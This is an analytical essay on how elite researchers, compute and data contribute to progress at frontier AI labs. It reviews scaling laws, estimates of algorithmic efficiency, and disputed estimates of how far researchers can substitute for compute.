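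Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its facilities to bombing reduced it by 0.05. If output follows a bell curve, the first loss would move a department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the second would move it to the 48th (own calculation). Only the effect of losing scientists persisted. Losing star scientists did much more harm, because stars attract other successful scientists.

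This is consistent with the finding that colleagues who stayed were no less productive. Output can still fall a great deal, because the department loses the papers that the dismissed scientists would have written and those of the good people who would have joined them.

The fourfold difference can't simply be carried over to AI, because the mix of inputs is different. Chemists and physicists in the 1930s needed laboratories, but mathematicians needed little more than a library, and even the physicists' equipment was cheap beside a modern data centre. If salaries made up most of a department's costs, then under the cost-share rule losing 10% of the staff would also do more damage than losing 10% of the facilities. At Anthropic, staff probably account for between a fifth and a third of research spending. Under the same rule, the ranking would reverse, and a 10% loss of compute would be two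 to four times as damaging as a 10% loss of average staff (own calculation).

The difference in persistence is more useful for AI, because it depends on how quickly a lab can replace what it has lost. Suppose staff account for a quarter of research effort and compute for three quarters, and that a lab can replace lost chips in six months but needs three years to find equally good people. Losing 10% of compute would reduce research effort by about 7.5% for half a year, or nearly 4% of a year's work. Losing 10% of staff would reduce it by 2.5% for three years, or 7.5% of a year's work (own calculations, with invented recovery times). The lab would therefore lose about twice as much research from the staff loss, even though compute accounts for three times as much of its research effort.

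German universities could rebuild after the war, but a lab may be unable to buy more chips because of a shortage or an export ban. If replacing the compute also took three years, the lab would lose about 22.5% of a year's work, three times the loss from the missing staff. Waldinger's result is therefore a poor guide for such a lab, though a good one for a company that can buy replacement compute.

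Ukraine has lost both scientists and research facilities in its war with Russia. Ganguli and Waldinger report in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists have published about 10% fewer papers since the Russian invasion. About 5% of the most prolific scientists now publish with a foreign affiliation, and the war has destroyed facilities at 22% of leading universities. Collaboration with Russian scientists has also fallen by more than 40%. Because these changes happened together, the 10% drop can't be divided between lost people and lost facilities.

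### How far the results apply to AI labs

Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in fields that need expensive equipment, and they leave open whether their later results apply to companies. Frontier AI research needs expensive equipment and is mostly done by companies. It also differs from academic biology in its secrecy, the size of its teams and the speed of its projects.

Researchers in an AI lab compete for compute much as mathematicians in a department compete for jobs. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold in under two years, so a new star there is unlikely to cost a colleague their job, but the star will want chips that others are using. If a new recruit received a fifth of a lab's experimental compute, colleagues sharing the rest would produce about 10% less, using the elasticity of 0.45 from Greenblatt's model (own calculation). That would more than cancel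 a benefit of 5% to 8% from working with the star. The lab could still gain if the star chose much better experiments than the colleagues would have run. Shared compute therefore lowers the estimate of what a star adds to other people's work, and makes the star's own research taste a larger part of their value.

Scarce compute also makes it harder for outsiders to replace a star. In biology, a newcomer with an ordinary grant could take up a dead star's subject. Few people outside the frontier labs can afford a large training experiment, so the successors would mostly be the star's own colleagues. Azoulay and colleagues checked for a similar difference within medicine by examining subfields that rely on large clinical trials, which need a lot of infrastructure. The results were similar to those in other subfields, but there were too few trial-based subfields to draw a confident conclusion.

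A lab gains more from a recruit when it publishes less, but the rest of the field gains less. An academic star's ideas reach other universities through papers, which may be why coauthors in other cities lost as much as nearby ones. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that the First World War and the boycott afterwards of scientists from Germany and its allies cut researchers off from recent foreign work. Basic science and its use in new technology both declined. A person who crosses such a barrier brings knowledge that the new employer can't get from a journal, as the Soviet visitor did for Diaconis. The advantage lasts until the knowledge spreads to other labs.

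Team size could have the largest effect, and it is the hardest to estimate. The life scientists' benefits were spread over 47 coauthors, many of whom had not written a paper with the star for years. In a frontier lab, one person might decide what goes into a training run that hundreds of people work on. If the 5% to 8% gain from medicine applied to 500 colleagues, a star would add the equivalent of 25 to 40 people's work. At Anthropic's average staff cost of about $1.3 million a year, that work would be worth $32 million to $52 million, at least as much as a superstar's typical pay. If the star affected only 50 close colleagues, it would be worth $3 million to $5 million (own calculations).

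The smaller number seems more realistic for most elite researchers, because the benefits in other fields went mainly to people who worked directly with the star. The larger number is possible for the few who direct whole training runs. But large teams, unlike many star professors' laboratories, have deputies who already know the work, which should reduce the loss when a leader leaves.

Short project cycles make the effect appear sooner and fade faster. In medicine, the loss took three to four years to show, while an AI lab may train several models in that time. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a method that raises it by 10% is worth about one month of ordinary progress (own calculation). A researcher who takes such a method to a rival gives the rival at most a month's advantage, unless the researcher keeps finding new methods. Estimates based on lasting damage are therefore probably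 too high for any single idea, but they may be about right for research taste, which should go out of date more slowly.

University coauthors got the star's help without paying for it, and Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the academic labour market doesn't fully reward stars for what they give to others. A company employs both the star and the colleagues, so it can pay the star for improving everyone's work. Adding a spillover estimate to a superstar's salary may therefore count the same benefit twice. High pay also makes a star's departure more damaging, because the new employer can then offer large packages to the star's closest collaborators, and the old lab may lose a whole team.

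There appears to be no published estimate of how colleagues' work changed when an elite AI researcher moved or died between 2024 and 2026. The study by Akcigit and colleagues ends in 2021 and measured the work of the researchers who moved, not the effect on their colleagues. Sudden deaths are probably too rare among the small, mostly young staff of the frontier labs to support a study like the one in medicine.

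Meta's hiring in 2025 moved far more people, but it was not a natural experiment, because Meta chose whom to approach and each researcher decided whether to leave. People are more likely to accept an offer when their current project is going badly, so a decline in the old team's results may have started before they left. A lab could run a better test using its internal records of experiments and code changes. It could compare teams that unexpectedly lost a senior researcher, for family reasons or because of a visa refusal, with similar teams that kept theirs. It would need to track how much compute each team received afterwards, because a team that loses its star may also lose the star's share of the chips.

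## Estimating what more compute and data add

The effect of compute is easier to measure than the effect of a star scientist. A lab can train the same kind of model at several sizes and see how much better the larger ones are, while economists studying star scientists had to rely on cases where one died or was expelled.

### The scaling laws

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss measures how badly it predicts. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that the loss follows a power law, with each doubling of compute reducing it by about the same percentage. With their exponent of about 0.05, twice the compute reduced the loss by only 3.4%, and ten times the compute reduced it by 11% (own calculations). But the pattern held over many doublings, so a lab could roughly predict a much larger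 model's loss before paying to train it.

More compute can go into a larger model or into more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best split. They fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable connection strengths) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that remains however much N and D grow, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so doubling either N or D doubles the compute.

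Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that labs should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With about the same compute, it outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

In the formula, extra compute reduces loss less when the lab has no more text to train on. Chinchilla's avoidable loss, the part above 1.69, is about 0.25. Ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more text, would reduce the avoidable loss by 29%. If the lab had no more text and put all the extra compute into a larger model, the reduction would be 18% (own calculations).

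The 2020 work had recommended putting more of the compute into model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies that traced the mistake partly to the small size of the 2020 models. At that size the two recipes performed about equally well, and they diverged only in larger runs. Kaplan's team was excellent, but it got a wrong answer partly because its experiments were too small.

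### What reinforcement learning changed

The loss measures only pretraining, so it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Kaplan, now at Anthropic, made this point in a December 2026 post, and the Japanese news site oaoage lists some of his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, less than o1. o1 differs mainly in that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason at length before answering.

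Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks long reasoning is the likely cause. A user can now get a better answer by using more compute on a question. The results of some recent models keep improving even when they use far more compute on a task than they ever used on one in training. A lab with more chips can therefore get better results from the same model.

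Pretraining still matters. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. He also published the loss of OpenAI's models since 2022. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

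Outsiders can't tell how much of this acceleration came from larger training runs, because OpenAI doesn't publish how much compute each model used. The test text also came from OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more code could improve quickly on this test without improving as much on other text.

### How fast algorithmic efficiency grows

The other way to get a better model is to use compute more efficiently. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the number of operations needed to match AlexNet, an image recognition system from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

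Estimates for language models are higher and vary a lot. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), put the gain at about threefold a year for pretraining. For the whole training process, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold by Parker Whitfill and colleagues in 2025 and tenfold by Ho in 2026. They also report that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years.

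| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7× | Image recognition, 2012–2019 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 1.5× in small runs, 2.5× in frontier runs | Pretraining |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2.5× (own calculation from the 700-fold fall) | Matching GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | Pretraining |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5× | Whole training process |
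| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | Matching scores on many tests |
| Ho, 2026 | 10× | Whole training process |

Broader measures tend to give higher estimates. The sixfold figure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is the easiest to follow step by step. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 test scores to place 179 models on a single capability scale, on which the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. To estimate how much of that came from compute, they compared Meta's Llama models, because each generation includes several sizes that share the same methods and data. Within a generation, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by one.

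That slope implies that ten times the training compute adds about 0.39 units, or roughly eight months of progress at the frontier, and that twice the compute adds about two and a half months (own calculations). This is probably the most direct estimate of the effect of more training compute, although the slope comes from only 12 models, all made by Meta.

Ho and colleagues then removed the effect of compute from the frontier trend, which left 0.297 units a year from better methods. A lab would need about six times the compute to gain that much by scaling alone, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 5.9. The 0.25 units a year they removed imply that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year (own calculation), close to the 4.1-fold that Gundlach and colleagues use.

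The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. The slope differs between the three Llama generations, which separately give gains of fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold. The full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. The method also counts everything that training compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress, including better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 27-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 46% of that growth and efficiency for 54%. Efficiency's share would be 42% if it grew only threefold a year and 60% if it grew tenfold (own calculations).

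### How much compute recent models used

Kaplan's December post supports the higher shares. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates had usually been too high. The operation count includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread.

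Epoch AI speculatively estimated that OpenAI's o1, released at the end of 2024, took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If training compute had followed the trend of 4.5-fold growth a year, a similar model would have used about 4 × 10²⁶ by the middle of 2026 (own calculation). Most Claude models used less than a quarter of that, so Anthropic reached the frontier with much less growth in training compute than the trend would suggest.

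This evidence has limits. In the same LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that a statement about "most" models could be true even if the largest, such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, used more. Anthropic may also be unusual. McCandlish, now one of its co-founders, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

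Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because the final training run is a small part of a lab's computing. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 80 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and would cost about $160 million, assuming the chips reach 35% of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour. That is less than 2% of the $8.945 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (own calculations). Much of the rest went to serving customers, and much went to research.

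### Whether compute buys algorithmic progress

If labs need compute to find better methods, some of the credit for algorithmic progress belongs to compute. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar share for OLMo 3, a family of open models from a non-profit institute. Labs would be unlikely to spend most of their research compute on experiments if they could find good ideas without them. Josh You and colleagues also estimated that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

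Epoch AI adds that many of the most important innovations came from companies with a lot of compute. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. But these companies also had some of the best researchers, so their record doesn't show how much of the innovation came from compute and how much from talent.

Gundlach and colleagues have better evidence, because they ran experiments. Ho and colleagues had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To test where such gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two each. Together they improved it 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. Even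 after adding other innovations from published studies, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small training runs.

The missing gains appear to come from scale. Before 2017, most language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, looks at many words at once and is easier to run on many chips. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a fairly poor loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain was 352-fold at the scale of 2023 training runs. Hoffmann's better balance of parameters and text added another 3.7-fold. These two changes account for 88% of the progress the researchers could reconstruct.

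Over ten years, an annual gain of 1.5-fold in small runs compounds to about 58-fold, and 2.5-fold in frontier runs to about 9,500-fold (own calculations). A lab without frontier compute would have got only a small fraction of the benefit from the same published ideas.

The 2023 figures are large extrapolations, since no model in these experiments had more than 29 million parameters. They also conflict with the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that progress had a negligible effect on how steeply performance improves with scale. But that study used historical models, and compute and methods improved together over the period, so their effects are hard to separate. An experiment that varies one at a time is more convincing on this point, even at a small scale.

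The problem may also be smaller for recent progress than for the whole period since 2012. Davidson thinks labs probably measure their efficiency gains every few months, at close to their current scale. Compute grows little between two such measurements, so scale can inflate the result only slightly. The compute needed for experiments is therefore the stronger reason to give compute some of the credit.

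### What more data adds

Hoffmann's formula implies that larger training runs need more text. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and a lab splits the increase evenly between model size and text, the text has to grow about 2.1-fold a year. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. That year, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the public stock of useful human text at around 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). At 2.1-fold a year, a lab would go from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in about four years, by 2028 (own calculation).

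A data shortage looks less urgent under Kaplan's figures. Under Hoffmann's rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of that stock (own calculation). Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' finding that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, which would prevent data from becoming a bottleneck.

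Data quality probably matters more than quantity for now. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that better data explains much of algorithmic progress, and Patel and Han's test supports this. On a logarithmic scale, newer data accounts for about two thirds of the gain they measured (own calculation from their figures of 12-fold for data and 3.7-fold for designs). Gundlach and colleagues used published studies to estimate that data selection adds no more than a threefold gain, but left the figure out of their totals because they considered it too uncertain. Both results come from small models, and neither covers the data that labs now use for reinforcement learning.

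That data looks quite different from web text. A reinforcement-learning environment consists of a task, the tools to attempt it and an automatic way to score the result. For a programming task, the environment might contain software with a known bug and tests that pass only when the model has fixed it. Where no automatic test exists, companies pay lawyers, doctors or scientists to write difficult questions and a marking guide. A single good task can take an expert hours to write, but a model can then attempt it thousands of times, and each further attempt requires only compute.

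A lab can also turn compute into training data by having a model generate millions of worked solutions, checking them and training on the correct ones. This synthetic data works best in mathematics and programming, where solutions are easy to check. In other fields, the lab still needs people or a trustworthy model to judge the answers.

Public figures on data spending are scarce. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI, which sells expert-written data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, and its rival Scale AI had $870 million. Their combined revenue, which came from many customers, was less than 40% of the $5 billion that OpenAI alone spent on research compute that year (own calculation). Data spending has probably risen since then. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement-learning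 environments over the following year. Even so, Anthropic spent almost nine times that amount on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

These totals suggest a much smaller elasticity for data than for compute, if labs spend their money well. But they leave out the lab staff who filter text and build environments, and the compute that generates synthetic data. Data might take up a large part of both the staff and compute budgets.

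### Who can get good data

Anyone can collect public web text, and several groups publish large, cleaned data sets. US export controls restrict chips but not ordinary text. Any company with enough money can buy commercial data, and sellers usually want more than one customer. When rivals can buy the same data, it improves all their models without giving any of them a lead. Google agreed in 2024 to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its content, Reuters reported, and OpenAI signed a deal with Reddit a few months later.

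Smaller labs can also copy data through distillation, which gives them the product of a rival's data work for the price of using the rival's model. Epoch AI mentions that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from interactions with Claude. A lab that copies data this way would still need its own environments for reinforcement learning.

Data from a lab's own products is harder to get. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, and a company with a popular coding assistant can see where the assistant fails and which suggestions programmers accept. A newcomer can't buy these records. Privacy rules and customer contracts limit how much of this data a lab may use, and nobody outside the labs has measured its value. Environments a lab builds for itself also stay private until someone who knows how to build them moves to a rival.

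### Dividing the credit for algorithmic progress

Even if algorithmic efficiency accounts for 54% of the growth in effective compute, researchers are not responsible for all of that share. They invent the algorithms, but the gains also depend on experiments, data and the increase in scale that makes some methods worthwhile.

A better calculation divides the growth in research effort between staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues measure that growth by averaging the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending. They cite estimates that staff numbers at frontier labs grow two- to threefold a year and chips about 3.3-fold. If staff account for between a fifth and a third of research spending, as Anthropic's accounts suggested, staff growth explains 16% to 28% of the growth in research effort. Applying that share to the 54% gives 9% to 15% of the growth in effective compute.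 The rest comes from compute, either in the final training run or in experiments (own calculations, taking staff growth as 2.5-fold).

On these numbers, a lab that bought the same chips but hired no additional staff would have increased its effective compute 16- to 20-fold a year rather than 27-fold (own calculation). The calculation assumes that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort and counts only the effect of adding staff.

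It also treats all researchers as average, which hides the value of a few exceptional ideas. Eight people at Google wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the gains they could reconstruct. Hoffmann's 3.7-fold improvement was equal to more than a year of pretraining progress at threefold a year (own calculations). These results are among the strongest evidence that a small group can change the course of the field. But at 2017 compute levels the gain from the transformer was about 77-fold rather than 352-fold, and Hoffmann's team needed more than 400 training runs to find its result. Google published both papers, so its rivals could use the ideas too.

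## Testing whether good researchers can make up for missing compute

The estimates of what staff and compute contribute hold for small changes around a lab's present mix. A lab that can't get enough chips, because of export controls or a lack of money, may have only a tenth of a rival's compute. Whether its researchers can close a gap that large depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. Published estimates range from about zero to about 2.6.

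### The production function

Economists write the link between inputs and output as a production function. The one that studies of AI labs usually borrow keeps the elasticity of substitution constant:

F = [γ K^ρ + (1 − γ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

F is research effort, K is research compute and L is research labour (not the loss, which is also written L in the scaling-law formula). The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. σ is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ is only shorthand. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

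Suppose one lab has K, L and F all equal to 1, and another has a tenth of the compute, so its K is 0.1. Setting γ to 0.5 gives compute and labour equal weight. We can then calculate how much labour the second lab would need to raise its F to 1.

With σ at 2.58, a lab with a tenth of the compute needs about two and a half times the staff to make up for the missing chips. In this case ρ is about 0.61 and the compute term is 0.5 × 0.1^0.61, or about 0.12, so the labour term must be about 0.88, which requires an L of about 2.5. With σ at 1, F is the square root of K × L, and the lab needs ten times the staff. With σ at 0.5, F equals 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L). The compute part of the denominator is 5, so F stays below one fifth however many people the lab hires (own calculations).

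The elasticity matters much less when the compute gap is small. A lab that loses a quarter of its compute needs 28% more staff to make up for it if σ is 2.58, 33% more if σ is 1 and 50% more if σ is 0.5 (own calculations).

Giving labour and compute equal weights also overstates how well researchers can replace compute. Anthropic's accounts suggested that staff make up between a fifth and a third of research spending. With weights of one third for labour and two thirds for compute, offsetting a tenfold loss of compute takes 4.5 times the staff when σ is 2.58 and 100 times the staff, more than any lab could hire, when σ is 1 (own calculations).

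In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu assume that a lab's algorithms improve at a speed of θ × A^φ × F^λ, where θ is a scaling constant, A is the quality of the lab's existing algorithms, and F is its research effort. The exponent φ captures whether new ideas get harder to find as A rises, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The example still holds, because two labs with equally good algorithms and the same F improve at the same speed, whatever φ and λ are.

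### Estimating the elasticity from wages and chip prices

Nobody can observe σ directly, so Whitfill and Wu inferred it from what labs bought. They assumed, as the cost-share rule does, that labs get their research as cheaply as possible. If chips become cheaper relative to staff, a lab that can easily swap one for the other will buy many more chips per person, and a lab that can't will hardly change its mix. In symbols, with w for the cost of an employee and r for the cost of a unit of compute:

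ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

Whitfill and Wu gathered data on wages, headcounts, chip rental prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one lab in one year. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that when staff become 1% more expensive relative to chips, compute per person rises by about 2.58%. This makes compute and staff strong substitutes.

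Whitfill and Wu then measured compute as the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. They did this because a lab that trains larger models may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra staff don't help without extra experiments.

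An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a lab responds by giving each researcher 100 times as much compute. Its compute spending per researcher has risen tenfold relative to wages, so it seems to have been keen to replace people with chips. But suppose its training runs have also grown 100-fold. Each researcher can then run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. Now the lab seems to have spent more because it had no alternative.

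The answer depends on which measure of compute is right, and that depends on how much a lab can learn about large models from small experiments. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter, because the ranges around the two estimates don't overlap. The range around 2.58 runs from about 1.3 to 3.9, and the range around −0.10 stays below 0.8 (own calculations from the published standard errors).

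### Problems with the data

The study's weakest estimate is the one for research compute. Whitfill and Wu based it on a single figure, a report by The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. The ratio conflicts with Denain and Wu's estimate for Epoch AI that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year.

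Differences in how spending is labelled may explain much of the conflict. When Whitfill and Wu posted their results on an online forum, one reader calculated that the $3 billion OpenAI classed as training spending in 2024 would have paid for about 50 models the size of GPT-4. OpenAI released far fewer, so much of the "training" money probably went to experiments.

The same reader found that the study's method implied about $30 million of research spending at OpenAI, although the company had spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill and Wu replied that such an error doesn't bias σ as long as it is unrelated to prices. If true research compute is always 30 times the estimate, the factor of 30 ends up in the constant and the slope stays the same. They still thought the gap should reduce confidence in their results.

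That reply defends the raw-compute estimate better than the one based on experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, dividing one by the other gives the same number of near-frontier experiments in every lab and every year. The data therefore contain no real variation in near-frontier experiments, the input that supposedly can't be replaced. Whitfill and Wu concede in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. Their experiments model also fits suspiciously well, explaining 98% of the variation in compute per employee. Part of that fit is automatic, because training compute is a control variable and the research compute figures are calculated from it.

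The labour data have gaps too. Headcounts include sales, product and office staff, which biases the estimate of σ unless researchers' share of the total stayed constant. OpenAI probably hired many more people outside research after ChatGPT became a mass product. If so, the study understates compute per researcher in the later years, when chips were cheapest relative to staff, and its raw-compute estimate of σ is too low. The wage data could bias σ upwards. Where company accounts were missing, Whitfill and Wu estimated pay from job adverts and salary websites and assumed that salary was always 40% of total pay. If stock became a larger part of pay, they understated the rise in wages and overstated σ.

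They reran the estimates on several subsets of the data and described the results as qualitatively similar. That description fits the experiments model, where σ stayed near zero or below it, but the raw-compute model is less stable. Its estimate drops from 2.58 to 1.49 for the years from 2020 on, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. An elasticity of 0.89 makes staff and compute mild complements, whereas 2.58 makes them substitutes.

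Another forum reader pointed out that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a lab can train a model of a given quality with half the operations, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality with the same chips. The effective price of compute has therefore fallen faster than the rental price of chips. Whitfill and Wu accepted that this would make their raw-compute estimate wrong.

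The correction moves σ towards 1. If chips halve in price relative to wages every two years and algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months (the rate Whitfill and Wu used in their reply), an estimate of 2.58 falls to about 1.4. At that value, a lab with a tenth of the compute would need about four times the staff under equal weights (both own calculations). The correction does not affect the experiments model, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs equally.

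A third critic doubted that labs' spending reveals the trade-off between researchers and compute. The critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. A lab with those returns should spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on research compute, but Anthropic seemed to spend far less on researchers. Whitfill and Wu agreed that labs may be unable to hire as fast as they would like and may get discounts on chips. If so, their spending doesn't reflect a free choice between the two.

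In the first version they posted, Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the experiments model. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer. Their later paper leaves the choice open because the raw-compute model has better data behind it. The labs hold better data themselves, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments consider requiring them to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. It describes the current evidence on whether compute limits progress as mixed.

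### Evidence from individual models

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, compared research teams that had different amounts of compute and talent, so they didn't need to assume anything about how labs respond to prices. Their data cover image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2021, 136 of them in the main analysis. They measured how far each model improved on the standard models of its time, and estimated how many operations its final training run took.

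Besiroglu and colleagues also needed a measure of the team's ability, which Whitfill and Wu's headcounts can't provide. They trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal from its authors' track records. The network had to reduce everything it used about the authors to one number, which became the ability score. The score predicted more than 55% of the variation in citations and journal quality, four to five times as much as common measures such as the authors' earlier citations.

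A 1% rise in the ability score was associated with about 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress, and a 1% rise in compute with about 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress. Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, with results tightly clustered around 1. On these numbers, a team with a tenth of the compute could keep up if its total ability were 3.3 to 3.9 times as great (own calculation). The score has no natural unit, so it is hard to know what a team four times as able would look like, though such an increase looks achievable.

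The models in this study were tiny by current standards, and many came from universities. The study counts only the final training run, not the trial runs before it, which probably adds noise and makes compute look less important than it was. It also suggests that a cost-minimising team should spend 56% to 71% of its research budget on people, far more than the fifth to a third that Anthropic spends. Frontier labs in 2026 depend on compute much more than image-recognition teams did in 2015, so the figure of 3.3 to 3.9 is too optimistic for them.

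An elasticity of about 1 is still the most reasonable guess. Besiroglu and colleagues found it in data that include ability, and correcting Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate moves it toward 1. Whitfill and Wu's other estimate, zero, relies on a count of experiments that never varies. But if the elasticity is 1, a lab with a tenfold shortage of chips would need at least ten times the staff to make up for it.

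### Research taste as extra compute

A lab short of chips is better off hiring people with the research taste to choose better experiments than simply hiring more people. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his colleagues have long lists of ideas they want to try. He said the hard part is deciding which ideas to pursue on imperfect evidence, because a change that helps a small model can hurt a large one.

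In the production function, taste multiplies compute. If a researcher's choices make each experiment twice as informative, 1,000 chips are as useful as 2,000, and 2K replaces K in the formula. Extra staff increase L instead, so σ limits how far they can make up for missing compute. The table repeats the earlier example, with equal weights and a tenth of the compute, for a lab whose taste doubles the yield of its experiments (own calculations).

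| Elasticity of substitution | Staff needed to catch up | Staff needed with double the yield | Research effort with the same staff | Same staff with double the yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.5 times | 2.2 times | 46% | 54% |
| 1 | 10 times | 5 times | 32% | 45% |
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | 18% | 33% |

Better research taste helps a lab with less compute most when hiring can't make up the difference. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 0.5, no amount of hiring gets the poorer lab above 20% of its rival's research effort, but doubling the yield of its experiments takes it from 18% to 33% with no new staff. At 2.58, the same improvement adds only eight points, and the lab could make up for its missing compute by hiring instead. Elite researchers are therefore worth more if compute is the bottleneck, provided that they are elite because they choose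 better experiments.

How much taste varies between researchers is much less certain than the arithmetic. In Epoch AI's example of the ten experiments, the superstar's choices yield 1.5 times as much as a very good researcher's. With an elasticity of 1 and compute weighted at two thirds, that is equivalent to 2.25 times the staff (own calculation). This would be a remarkable contribution from one person, if one person really chose all the experiments, but it would fall far short of making up for a tenfold shortage of chips.

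In this example, if two experiments in ten succeed and all successes are equally valuable, a researcher with perfect judgement could get at most five times as many successes from the same compute, so a lab with a tenth of the compute would still be behind. The limit would be higher if a few ideas were worth far more than the rest, as the transformer was, because choosing one of them could outweigh hundreds of ordinary successes.

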